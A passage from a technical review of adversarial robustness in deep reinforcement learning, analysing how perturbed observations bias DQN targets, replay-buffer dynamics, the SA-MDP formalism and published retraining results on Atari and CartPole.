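margin = 0.10 + d − 20,000 d³

At d = 0 the margin rises with d, so FGSM lowers the input by 0.02. This increases the margin to 0.24, which makes the agent safer. Raising the input by 0.02 would have reduced the margin to −0.04 and changed the action. Ten-step PGD also fails if it starts from the clean input, because it gets stuck near d = −0.004, where the margin is still 0.097. If it starts at a random point within the budget, it succeeds about 40% of the time.

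Training against FGSM rewards a network for developing a loss surface with misleading gradients, since the loss is then low at the points FGSM reaches. Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 that classifiers trained this way could resist FGSM but fail completely against PGD. In the same year, *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, traced such failures to misleading gradients and showed that perturbations computed on a different network could do more damage than those computed on the network itself.

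The finding still stands, but researchers no longer regard one-step training as hopeless. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) got good protection against PGD by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. They also described how a classifier can suddenly lose that protection during training. Such failures happen mostly at larger budgets than the Atari studies used. A common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, eight times the one in Zhang and colleagues' test.

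Misleading gradients are therefore only a conjectured explanation for the poor results of retrained DQNs. Fischer and colleagues' Pong scores fell when the attack took more than one step, which fits this explanation, but several steps usually do more damage than one even to a network with ordinary gradients. Fischer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both started PGD from the clean frame, and with k steps of size ε/k, a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changes sign. More steps therefore don't guarantee a stronger attack, and even the scores that held up may be too optimistic. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* tried 50 random starting points per frame on PPO agents trained with its own defence. By the end of training, different starting points rarely led to very different policies, which is some evidence against hidden weak spots,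 but only for that defence.

The third explanation is the label leak that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found in classifiers. Attacks on Q-networks already use their remedy of computing the perturbation from the network's own top-ranked output. This may help less with a Q-network, because a good agent's top-ranked action is usually the right one. The pattern of signs in an attacked frame could then reveal which action the network would have ranked first on the clean frame. An agent that relied on this clue should play better on attacked frames than on clean ones.

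The published scores give little sign of this. The fine-tuned agents in *Deep-Attack* scored lower under PGD than on clean frames in four games, and scored the same under both conditions on Pong. Fischer and colleagues' training frames contained an even more useful clue, because they both revealed the preferred action and strengthened it. Yet their Pong agent played as well as the ordinary DQN without that clue. One could test this directly by training one DQN on perturbations computed from its preferred action and another on perturbations computed from a random action, then attacking both with the same method.

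## Bootstrapped targets and the missing correct label

Adversarial training of a classifier assumes that the label is known, remains correct after the perturbation, and does not depend on the network. A DQN is given no labels and computes its own targets. Whether the best action stays the same after a perturbation depends on the environment and the perturbation budget.

### A target that depends on the network

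The closest counterpart to a class label is the best action, but an Atari game returns only a score. Mnih and colleagues note that feedback on an action may arrive thousands of time steps later. The agent also learns only about the action it took, out of the 4 to 18 available in their games. The usual substitute for a label is the action the network ranks highest. Zhang and colleagues treat this action as the label but put "correct" in quotation marks. In an untrained agent this action is close to a guess, so training the network to keep choosing it under attack would entrench a mistake.

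A DQN trains on the bootstrapped target y rather than on action labels. Mnih and colleagues point out that this target depends on the network's weights, whereas the targets in supervised learning are fixed before learning begins.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes value learning as repeated supervised regression. The program computes targets from its current estimates, fits a model to them, and starts again with the new estimates. Within one round the targets are fixed labels, so the classifier recipe of perturbing the input s and keeping the target y would carry over. But the next round's targets come from the network that this round produced, so any error in that network's values becomes part of the next labels.

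In a DQN, a new round begins when the program updates the target network. The program can copy the current weights every few episodes or, as Murphy also describes, mix in a small share of them at every step, for example 0.1%. Both methods make the targets change more slowly, but the targets still depend on what the network has learned.

### How a small error in the target grows

If the next frame in a stored transition is an attacked one, the program computes its target from s̃′ instead of s′. The reward is still the true one, so the error in the target is

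δ = γ [ maxₐ′ Q(s̃′, a′; θ⁻) − maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) ]

With a budget of one brightness step, a single δ may be small. But the network learns the wrong target, and targets computed later for earlier frames include the error.

The simplest case to work out is one where every target is wrong by the same δ and the task never ends. Let T again be the operation that replaces every estimate with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If every value is too high by c, the right-hand side is too high by γc, so T(Q* + c) = Q* + γc. Learning settles when another update changes nothing:

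Q* + c = T(Q* + c) + δ = Q* + γc + δ

This gives an error in the values of c = δ / (1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so an error of 0.01 in each target could grow to 1, the reward for winning a point in Pong.

The error takes time to build up. Each update of the target network turns an existing error c into γc + δ. If the network fully fits its targets between updates, the error after k updates is δ(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). The DQN that Behzadan and Hsu trained on CartPole copied its weights every 500 steps for 100,000 steps. Those 200 copies are enough for an error of about 87δ. The same formula limits the error near the end of an episode, because the last target is the reward alone. The estimated value of a state with ten bootstrapped steps left can be wrong by at most 9.6δ.

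A constant error has the same effect as an extra reward of δ at every step, so it matters only if the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts. In CartPole, where each step earns 1 point, an error of −0.5 would still leave half a point per step, and keeping the pole upright would still be best. With an error of −1.5, each step would appear to lose half a point, and the best policy would be to drop the pole at once. A tiny perturbation is unlikely to cause such a large error.

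Uneven errors are more dangerous because they can change how actions rank. If every target is within δ of its correct value, the learned values are wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ). One action's value may be too high by that amount and another's too low, so the learned values can rank two actions in the wrong order if their true values differ by less than 2δ/(1 − γ), or 200δ at γ = 0.99. This is a worst case, but in many Atari frames the best two actions have nearly equal values.

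### Why real attacks produce a less regular error

An attacker often perturbs only a share p of the frames. A network trained with squared error learns the average of its targets, so the average error per update is pδ and the final error is pδ/(1 − γ). With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.99, that is 40δ. By this calculation, the harm grows in proportion to p, with no threshold at which learning fails.

Behzadan and Hsu argued for a threshold at an attack probability p of one half. Their analysis also finds a bias in the value updates, even though it assumes that the next frame is clean. In their case the bias comes from the input, because an attacked frame looks like one state but is stored with the reward and next frame of another. They conclude that the effect of this bias declines only if the probability of drawing a clean entry keeps rising, and then reduce this condition to p < 0.5. That reduction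 is doubtful, because at a constant attack probability the clean share of the buffer settles at 1 − p, so it stops rising whether p is 0.4 or 0.8. Their CartPole results fit a threshold of one half, but would fit 0.6 or 0.7 equally well.

The direction of the error can also vary, because FGSM is designed to change the choice of action, not the value of the frame. The softmax probabilities in its loss depend only on the differences between Q-values. In the invented network used earlier to illustrate FGSM, the attack changed the values of "up" and "down" from 2.00 and 1.90 to 1.94 and 1.96, which flipped the agent's choice and lowered the maximum by 0.04. Adding 5x₂ to both Q-functions, where x₂ is the second input value, leaves the difference between them unchanged, so FGSM makes the same perturbation. The values then go from 3.00 and 2.90 to 3.04 and 3.06, so the choice still flips, but the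 maximum rises by 0.06.

Errors in both directions may partly cancel, but taking a maximum tends to bias the target upward. Suppose two actions are both worth 1, and a perturbation independently moves each estimate up or down by 0.1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 1.1 in three cases out of four and 0.9 in the fourth. That averages 1.05, so the target is too high on average. Double DQN can instead make the target too low if the attack causes the current network to select a worse action and the target network still scores that action correctly.

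The attacker also usually targets different weights from those that compute the training target. The attacker perturbs a frame to fool the current network during play, but the program may draw that frame from the buffer much later and evaluate it with the lagging copy. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations often work even on separately trained policies, so they probably work on a slightly older copy of the same network. A perturbation may lose most of its effect after its frame has been in the buffer for hundreds of thousands of steps, which would make the frame's δ smaller.

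Training can also correct part of the error. Under stored perturbation, the attacked frame s̃′ is the input of the next transition, so the network learns what followed it. If a given screen always produced the same attacked frame, and no other screen produced it, the network could learn that frame's true value and δ would shrink to zero. But FGSM computes new perturbations as the network changes, so training keeps producing attacked frames whose values the network has not yet learned.

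This dependence on the current network also removes the guarantee that the values settle. The contraction argument compares two tables of values on the same next frame. If the attacker uses the table to choose the frame, two nearly identical tables may lead to different frames with very different values. Venkatesh and colleagues mention a similar problem with the pessimistic target, which is not always a contraction and may have no fixed point. The figure of 100δ is therefore a guide to how strongly bootstrapping can amplify an error, not a prediction for a retrained Atari agent. The early studies published scores instead of Q-values, so the size of δ can't be determined from them.

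### When the best clean action is the wrong lesson

Even a trainer who knew the best action in every state without an attack might teach the agent the wrong thing. The value of an action depends on how well the agent will play afterwards, and an agent under attack will make more mistakes. Suppose a robot can take a short path along a cliff, worth 10 points, or a detour worth 8. The short path has four steps beside the edge, and at each one an attack has a one in ten chance of sending the robot over the edge, which scores 0. The short path is then worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6 points on average, so the detour is better.

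Q-learning on true frames would not account for this, because its target uses the maximum over the next actions, as if the agent were certain to choose correctly from then on. It would value the short path at 10 however often the robot fell during training. Sarsa, a related method whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, would learn the lower value.

Nor is there a single right action to teach when the same observation can come from true states that call for different actions.

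### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang and colleagues formalised the problem in 2020 as the SA-MDP. It has the usual states S, actions A, rewards R, transition probabilities p and discount factor γ, plus a set B(s) for each state s, which contains every observation the adversary may show when the true state is s. The adversary is a rule ν that picks one observation ν(s) from B(s). The agent chooses its action from π(a | ν(s)), and the environment moves on from the true state. The value of policy π under attack satisfies

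V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The attack enters this equation only through the observation the policy acts on. Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. This assumption fits an attack on a trained network but not on one that is still learning.

For a fixed policy, finding the strongest adversary is an ordinary decision problem. The adversary's actions are the observations it may show the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. A strongest adversary therefore always exists, and a Bellman update with a minimum over B(s) converges to the policy's value against it. Choosing the policy is harder because each policy has its own strongest adversary. Zhang and colleagues call a policy optimal if, from every state, it does at least as well against its strongest adversary as any other policy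 does against its own.

Their three-state example shows what can go wrong. The rewards are:

| True state | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0 | 1 |
| S₂ | 1 | 0 |
| S₃ | 1 | 0 |

The adversary may show any of the three states in place of any other. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The best clean policy gets this return from every state when there is no attack, but it gets 0 under attack because the adversary can always show a state that prompts the wrong action. A policy that picks either action with equal probability earns an average reward of 0.5 per step, so its expected return is 50. This stays the same under attack because the policy ignores its observations.

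This environment has eight deterministic policies. Six of them take different actions in different states, and the adversary can reduce all six to 0 in the same way. Always taking action 1 is worth 100 from S₂ or S₃, but an agent that starts in S₁ stays there and earns nothing. Always taking action 2 moves the agent through all three states, with a reward only in S₁, and is worth about 33. Each of the eight policies is therefore worth less than 50 from at least one state.

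This proves that a deterministic policy may not be enough in an SA-MDP, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy. This matters for DQN because a trained DQN acts deterministically. In this environment, no amount of retraining could make its greedy policy as good as choosing actions at random from all three states.

Allowing random policies does not solve the problem. A policy that is best everywhere must have a value of 100 from S₂ and S₃, because always taking action 1 achieves that. It must therefore take action 1 with certainty whatever state the adversary shows, including S₁. But then its value from S₁ is 0, while choosing at random gives 50. So an SA-MDP may have no optimal policy among those that depend only on the current observation.

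Both results use a strict standard, since the policy must be best from every state at once. In a small problem like this, one can still find a policy that gives the best return from a single known starting state. Zhang and colleagues also suggest studying policies that remember earlier observations, which the theorems do not cover.

They also prove a more hopeful bound. The value lost to the strongest adversary is at most a constant times the largest change that a perturbation makes to the policy's action probabilities. The constant is

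2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max |R|

In the three-state example, the bound's multiplier is 19,802. An attack there can reduce the return by at most 100, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point. A greedy DQN's action either stays the same or changes completely, so for a DQN the bound implies only that an attack is harmless if it never changes an action.

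### What if small perturbations never change the best action?

The three-state example depends on an adversary that can disguise any state as any other. In Pong, an attacker who can change each pixel by only one brightness step out of 255 cannot hide the ball or draw a second one, because two screens with the ball in different places differ by far more than that where the ball appears. The best move for the true screen should therefore also be the best response to its attacked version.

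Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, made this a formal assumption. Their consistency assumption requires that every observation within the budget has the same best action as the true state:

argmaxₐ Q*(s̃, a) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a) for every state s and every s̃ in B(s)

Under this assumption, they prove that an optimal robust policy exists. It is deterministic, depends only on the current observation, and is the same as the best clean policy. A policy under attack is still a way of acting in the original environment, so it cannot do better than the best clean policy does without an attack. The best clean policy does equally well under attack, because the adversary can never change its action.

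In the three-state example, which violates the assumption, the best clean policy would keep its full value of 100 if the adversary could only swap S₂ and S₃. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds this restriction into the problem by letting the adversary show only observations that share the true state's best action. The existence result is the same.

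The proof is easy given the assumption, so its usefulness depends on how often the assumption holds. Li and colleagues show that any exception must lie within the perturbation budget ε of a state where several actions tie for best, or where Q* jumps and the best action changes. They estimate that these exceptions occupy a volume of about εᵈ in a d-dimensional state space, which is negligible for an Atari screen.

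That estimate looks too optimistic. If Q* is continuous, ties occur along the whole border between regions where different actions are best, whereas the estimate would be right for exceptions around isolated points. On a square with sides of length 1 and a budget of 0.01, the exceptions around a single point cover an area of 0.0004, while those around a straight border across the square cover 0.02. The volume is also a poor guide to how often an agent meets such states, because real game screens are a tiny fraction of all possible images. But the competing actions have almost equal values near a continuous border, so choosing the wrong one there reduces the return only slightly. Jumps in Q* are more serious, for example where a small difference in position determines whether the paddle can still reach the ball.

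### Why an accurate Q-network can still be fooled

Li and colleagues argue that ordinary DQNs are easy to attack, even if the best clean policy is already robust, because a DQN only approximates Q* and its training keeps the average error small rather than the largest one. They construct a case in which the average error is arbitrarily small and the policy is right in almost every state, yet every state has a damaging observation nearby.

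A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the state be a number between 0 and 1, and suppose the network picks the wrong action only on 100 intervals, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.01 apart. The network is right on 99% of states, but every state is within 0.005 of a wrong interval, so an attacker who can shift the state by 0.005 can fool the agent everywhere. This could not happen if the network's maximum error over all states were small.

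To reduce the largest error, they trained a DQN called CAR-DQN to fit the clean target even on the worst observation within the budget:

max over s̃ in B(s) of | r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s̃, a; θ) |

This is close to the classifier recipe, which pairs a perturbed input with an unperturbed label. The label still comes from the network, but the attack does not directly alter it. Li and colleagues started from an ordinary DQN released by Zhang's group and trained it for another 4.5 million steps, gradually raising the perturbation budget to 1/255. The scores below are averages over 50 episodes under a ten-step PGD attack with the same budget.

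| Game | Ordinary DQN, clean | Ordinary DQN, attacked | CAR-DQN, clean | CAR-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 | 22 | 1,307 | 1,243 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 49,700 | 43,286 |

In these games, at this budget, a single deterministic policy can play well both with and without the attack. The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained on attacked frames failed on the same four games at the same budget, so their failure must come from the targets, the training data or the optimization, not from the absence of a good robust policy. The table does not prove the consistency assumption, because nobody knows Q* for these games, and it does not show whether such policies exist at larger budgets.

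Most of CAR-DQN's protection seems to come from fitting clean targets on perturbed inputs, so part of its success may have little to do with the theory about maximum errors. The method gives extra weight to transitions with large errors to approximate the maximum over all states. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues weighted all transitions equally but kept the worst-case inputs, and the agents still scored 20.7 on Pong, 30.9 on Freeway and 1,316 on BankHeist under PGD. The extra weight made a large difference only on RoadRunner, where it raised the score under attack from 36,760 to 48,230.

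### A good policy may exist and be hard to find

Policy-gradient methods show a larger gap between what theory allows and what training achieves. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained agents on simulated robots against the strongest adversary they could learn. In theory, with an adversary that cannot change the best action, the same policy is best with and without an attack. In practice, training under attack cost between 32% and 72% of the clean return:

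| Task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, worst attack | Trained under attack, clean | Trained under attack, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

The researchers attribute the problem to the search for a policy. Gradient methods stop at policies that no small adjustment can improve, and a strong adversary creates more of these stopping points, many of them robust but with low returns. They support this with a two-state example in which training under attack can settle on a robust policy that achieves less than half as much as ordinary training, measured from the worst possible value.

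The theory may also fit these robots poorly. The existence proofs assume finitely many actions, so one action can be best for a whole neighbourhood of states. A robot chooses torques from a continuous range, and the best torque usually changes a little whenever a joint angle changes. The consistency assumption therefore fails almost everywhere, though only slightly. Some of the lost return may reflect a real conflict between clean performance and robustness.

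## Training data that change with the agent and the attacker

Wrong targets aside, retraining is also difficult because a DQN generates its own training examples by playing. Under attack, these examples change for three reasons. Each new policy takes the agent to different states. FGSM computes perturbations from the current weights, so every learning update also changes the attack. The replay buffer also keeps perturbations that the attacker computed against older weights.

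When a classifier trains on attacked images, the attack changes with the weights too, but the same images return in every epoch (a full pass through the dataset), whereas a DQN may not receive the same frame again. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this repetition by saving each image's perturbation and building on it in the next epoch. This works because perturbations computed against a classifier in any of the three preceding epochs were almost as effective on the current one, with a ratio above 0.93 for both errors and losses. On MNIST, one attack step per epoch, accumulated over 40 epochs, raised the loss as much as 35 steps from a clean image. The saved perturbations were reset from time to time because the weights change quickly early in training, and perturbations from then tended to be useless later.

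The attack on a DQN also has a less stable target, because FGSM works against the action that the network currently prefers, and that preference changes often. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update changed the preferred action of a double DQN in about 9% of states on Atari games. At that rate, the preferred action in each state changes roughly a million times over ten million updates, compared with about ten label changes per image when a digit classifier trains to convergence. On Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states after the score had stopped improving. The preferred action changed less often with an algorithm that widens the gaps between action values, so many of the changes probably occur where two actions look almost equally good. The changes continued when the researchers held the data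 distribution fixed, so the attack would keep changing even if the agent kept visiting the same states.

Behzadan and Munir wrote in 2017 that random draws from the buffer restore the independent, identically distributed examples that supervised learning assumes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes a weaker claim, because the examples in the buffer come from a sequence of changing policies. Recent theory has not solved this problem. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) gives guarantees for DQNs whose replayed examples depend on one another, but only if the distribution of those examples stays fixed.

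### Old attacks in the replay buffer

The double DQN that Schaul and colleagues studied updates once every four moves, using 32 transitions each time, so it uses each transition about eight times. If a full buffer holds a million transitions, the average sampled transition is 500,000 moves old, and the network has had 125,000 updates since then. Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole agent had a buffer of 50,000 transitions. With uniform sampling, the average sampled transition would be 25,000 steps old, and the program would have replaced the target network 50 times since then.

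Adversarial training is meant to use perturbations that fool the current network. If a stored perturbation no longer fools it, the agent is in effect training on a slightly noisy frame and learns little about the current attack. This may still help, since Kos and Song's A3C agents gained some protection from training on noise. But the final test uses perturbations computed against the finished weights, while most of those the agent trained on were computed against earlier weights.

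Neither Behzadan and Munir nor Behzadan and Hsu report how many stored perturbations still fooled the network when the program sampled them. An experimenter could easily measure this by storing each clean frame with its attacked version and comparing the network's preferred actions on the two.

Old data are an even bigger problem for an attacker that learns by playing against the agent. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent and such an attacker in turns. In *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024), Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues point out that games recorded against one version of the agent cannot train an attacker for the next. Training in turns therefore relied on algorithms such as PPO, which use only fresh data. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues add that training in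 turns needs about twice as many samples. Their method avoids this by deriving the attacker from the agent's current value estimates.

Drawing recent transitions more often would also make the perturbations fresher. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this on simulated humanoid robots without an attacker. A sampler that favoured recent transitions but could still draw any of them improved learning by 12.9% over uniform draws, measured by the area under the learning curve. Another sampler, whose draws had the same average age but were more sharply concentrated, did 41.4% worse than uniform draws. The benefit of recent data was largest when the program replayed few transitions per step. Favouring recent data has a further drawback for an agent under attack, which would train less on the clean frames from before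 the attack.

### How quickly attacked frames fill the buffer

Suppose the buffer is full of clean frames when the attack begins, and each new transition replaces the oldest one. With a capacity of N transitions and an attack probability p, the expected share of transitions that start from an attacked frame after t steps is

attacked share = p · min(t/N, 1)

For the CartPole buffer, with N = 50,000, this gives:

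| Steps since the attack began | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| 12,500 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 25,000 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 50,000 or more | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

Behzadan and Munir suggested that recovery on Atari began once attacked experience reached a "critical mass" in the buffer. Their agents recovered at p = 0.2, where the attacked share never exceeds 20%, so any critical share must be 20% or less. In a buffer of 50,000, an agent attacked at p = 0.8 would reach 20% after 12,500 steps, and one attacked at p = 1.0 after 10,000. A larger buffer would delay both, but the agents attacked most often would still reach 20% first, even though they were the ones that failed to recover.

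A critical mass of attacked frames might therefore be necessary for recovery, but it cannot be enough. It also does not easily explain why NoisyNet agents began to recover sooner than agents with ordinary random exploration. The attacked share depends only on p, t and N, so both kinds of agent would have had the same share at the same step if their buffers were the same size. Attacked frames also appear in the batches quickly. Once they make up 10% of the buffer, about 97% of uniformly drawn batches of 32 contain at least one.

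Buffer turnover fits the failed CartPole runs better. Behzadan and Hsu began the attack after the agent had converged. Their plot covers roughly 120,000 steps, enough to replace the whole buffer more than twice. At p = 0.8 and 1.0, the score peaked early and then fell. They attribute the peaks to clean experience from before the attack, whose effect disappeared about 50,000 steps into the attack, when new experience had overwritten the last of it. At p = 0.8, a fifth of the buffer was still clean after that, but those clean frames came from an agent that was already playing badly. The runs at p = 0.2 and 0.4 recovered "rather quickly", but the score axis is marked only up to 400 of the possible 500 points, which suggests that they did not return to the maximum.

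### Must clean frames be the majority?

Behzadan and Hsu tried to derive the limit on p, the probability that the attacker perturbs any given observation, from the contents of the buffer. They assume that every perturbation succeeds in changing the agent's action. In some of the stored transitions that begin with an observation s, the agent really was in state s. In the others, it was in another state u, and the attacker made u look like s. The agent chose the same action in both cases because it saw the same observation, but in the attacked transitions the reward and the next state result from taking that action in u.

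Let Y_clean and Y_attacked be the average targets from the two kinds of transition, and let q be the attacked share of the transitions that begin with s. The expected error of the network's value V(s) is then

(1 − q) · Y_clean + q · Y_attacked − V(s)

(In the paper, the weights on the two targets add up to the probability of drawing s at all. Here they add up to 1, so that they can be compared with V(s).) Compared with training on clean transitions only, the attack shifts the target by

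bias = q · (Y_attacked − Y_clean)

To get from this bias to their limit of p < 0.5, Behzadan and Hsu drop the requirement that the share of clean transitions grow, which cannot be met under a constant attack. They instead require the probability of a clean transition to exceed p when draws are uniform and the attacker is satisfied with any wrong action.

The replacement only requires clean transitions to outnumber attacked ones, which does not remove the bias. If the clean target is 10, the attacked target is 0, and q is 0.4, a network trained with squared error settles at 6.

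A majority can matter with a different loss function, although Behzadan and Hsu do not argue this. With absolute error, the network learns the median of its targets instead of the average, so in the same example it would learn 10 for any q below one half and 0 for any q above it. The Huber loss, which Zhang and colleagues used, behaves like squared error for small errors and like absolute error for large ones. With the switch at an error of 1, the network learns about 9.3 at q = 0.4 and about 0.7 at q = 0.6. The values learned by a DQN trained with this loss could therefore change fairly sharply near q = 0.5 when attacked and clean targets are far apart.

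Even then, q can differ from p. Behzadan and Hsu require their condition to hold for every state, but some states are much rarer than others. Suppose the agent visits u ten times as often as s, and whenever the attacker perturbs u, it makes u look like s. At p = 0.2, there are 0.2 × 10 = 2 attacked transitions for every 0.8 clean ones among those recorded as s, so q is 71%, although the attacker perturbs only one frame in five.

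The derivation also assumes uniform sampling, but the settings listed for the CartPole agent include prioritized replay. If the program drew each attacked transition 1.5 times as often as a clean one, a buffer with 40% attacked transitions would produce batches with 50%. An agent can also recover despite biased values, because those values can still rank the actions correctly. The condition p < 0.5 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery.

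### Attacked moves as exploration

An attack during training also changes which actions the agent tries. In Pattanaik and colleagues' procedure, as in stored perturbation, the environment receives the action the fooled agent chooses. CartPole has two actions, so a DQN with an exploration rate of 0.02 takes the action it does not prefer about 1% of the time. If an attacker perturbs 40% of the frames and always succeeds, this rate rises to about 40%.

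These extra moves differ from random exploration because an attack on the preferred action tends to produce the same mistake in similar situations, whereas a random move may be any available action. At p = 1.0, if every attack succeeded, a CartPole agent would take the action it prefers on the true observation only when an occasional random move happened to select it.

Behzadan and Hsu proposed to use such mistakes more selectively. They argue that ordinary adversarial training wastes samples by attacking every state with equal probability, although a wrong action costs far more in some states than in others. Their alternative, adversarially guided exploration (AGE), changes only the exploratory moves. Whenever the agent would normally choose at random, it picks action a with probability

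ζ(s, a) = exp( [max_b Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)] / T ) / Σ_c exp( [max_b Q(s, b) − Q(s, c)] / T )

Here T is a temperature equal to the current exploration rate. The maximum is the same in every term, so it cancels and leaves a softmax of the negative Q-values, which makes the agent explore actions more often the lower their Q-values are. If two actions have Q-values of 50 and 49, the agent picks the worse one in 73% of exploratory moves at an exploration rate of 1, and in practically all of them at 0.1. Exploratory moves therefore become rarer but more harmful as the exploration rate falls during training.

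Behzadan and Hsu chose this form so that the agent would keep trying every action indefinitely. It is doubtful that it would with more than two actions. With values of 10, 9 and 0 and an exploration rate of 0.1, the middle action is e⁹⁰ times less likely to be chosen than the worst, so the agent would practically never test whether its value of 9 is correct.

Behzadan and Hsu present adversarially guided exploration (AGE) as a way to train with fewer perturbed observations, but their algorithm uses none. It imitates the effect of a successful attack on the agent's behaviour, while the agent still sees true observations. An agent could learn from this how to recover after a bad move, but not how to respond to a perturbed frame.

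Later work gives some support to exploring with actions that look bad. In *Counteractive RL*, Korkmaz (2026) had agents take their lowest-valued action and reported a 248% improvement over the baseline on an Atari benchmark limited to 100,000 interactions. Korkmaz proves that such actions produce larger prediction errors on average than random ones, provided that the network has learned little so far. At that stage, the lowest-valued action is almost a random choice with respect to the real reward, so trying it gives up little reward. The proof does not apply to an agent that already plays well, whose lowest-valued action is usually a bad one.

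To test AGE, Behzadan and Hsu trained a second DQN as an attacker that could force the CartPole agent to take its lowest-valued action, with a penalty of 1 each time it did so. They report that this attacker reduced the AGE agent's score by less than it reduced an ordinary agent's, and needed more forced moves to do so. Its strategy was also still changing after 100,000 training steps, whereas the strategy of the attacker trained against the ordinary agent had stabilized after about 90,000.

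The published plots do not fit this account. The scales on the plot labelled AGE run from 450 to 490 lost points and from 7.5 to 25 forced moves. Those on the plot labelled as the ordinary agent's run from 380 to 480 points and from 10 to 50 moves. The most likely explanation is that the captions are swapped. The plot labelled AGE also matches Behzadan and Hsu's separate benchmark, in which an ordinary DQN lost 491 points to about seven forced moves. If the captions are swapped, AGE made the agent more resistant to attack, but the agent still lost most of its 500 points.

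This is thin evidence for a training method. CartPole has only four input values and two actions, and the study reports no repeated runs. The attacker in the test forced the same kind of move that AGE uses in training, and did not perturb the AGE agent's observations. Behzadan and Hsu also claim that AGE needs far fewer samples than adversarial training, but they compare ordinary learning that uses unusual exploration to recovery under an observation attack. The abstract mentions a comparison with noise on the network's weights, but the results do not include one.

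### When the score collapses

When the agent's score falls, the data change even on frames that the attacker leaves alone. An agent in Breakout that keeps missing the ball never reaches a screen with only a few bricks left, so it stops collecting examples of how to play there. In CartPole, a buffer of 50,000 transitions holds 100 perfect episodes of 500 steps. In Behzadan and Hsu's benchmark, the trained attacker forced most of its moves near the start and ended episodes after about nine steps, so the same buffer would hold more than 5,000 failures and almost nothing from later in an episode. Random attacks on observations are less efficient, but they also shorten episodes. The old examples of good play stay in the buffer for at most N steps, and an agent that has not recovered by then learns mainly from its own poor play.

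Keeping examples of good play would not necessarily solve the problem. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a double DQN, made two copies of it, and froze one. The frozen copy kept playing Atari games, while the other trained only on the data from those games. Neither copy was attacked, but the learning copy's performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

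They trace this mainly to actions that are rare in the data. A network may overestimate the value of an action that the player seldom takes. In ordinary training the agent would then try that action, find that it is bad, and lower its estimate, but a passive learner cannot try it. Wrong targets made the problem worse but were not its main cause. In a related experiment, two networks started from different weights and trained on one player's data. Giving the passive network the active network's exact targets closed only a small part of the gap. *DisCor* (2020) calls the missing process corrective feedback and argues that replaying data from older Q-functions can also weaken it.

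An agent under attack is partly in the position of the passive learner. At p = 0.4, it still acts on its true preferences in 60% of frames and can discover when they are wrong. At p = 1.0, it can discover errors only in its preferences for attacked frames, and the attack changes whenever the weights do. This may be one reason the DQNs that Behzadan and Munir attacked on every frame later played badly on clean ones. Ostrovski and colleagues found that passive learning did much less harm in Pong, probably because the game has only three distinct actions and many choices between them have no lasting consequences. Pong is therefore a relatively easy game for retraining experiments.

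The loss of good states could also produce an apparent threshold. Suppose an agent needs five clean frames in a row to get out of trouble. The chance that five given frames are all clean is (1 − p)⁵, which is 33% at p = 0.2, 8% at p = 0.4 and 0.03% at p = 0.8. If only these values are tested, a smooth rise in difficulty might look like a sharp limit. Testing p = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with several buffer sizes would help separate the explanations. If the majority of transitions decides the outcome, recovery should fail at about the same p whatever the buffer's capacity. If the loss of good play decides it, a larger buffer should give the agent more time and let it recover at higher values of p.

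## Keeping perturbed frames out of value learning

If perturbed targets and perturbed data caused the early failures, a DQN should learn normally when its value estimate trains on clean frames. Resistance to attack would then have to come from a separate part of the training. Fischer and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2020) built agents of this kind. Both kept scoring on Atari games under attacks that left an ordinary DQN scoring almost nothing.

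### A second network that plays

The 2019 method, Robust Student-DQN (RS-DQN), divides the agent into two networks with the same architecture. The Q-network estimates values, and the student network chooses the moves. Training repeats four steps:

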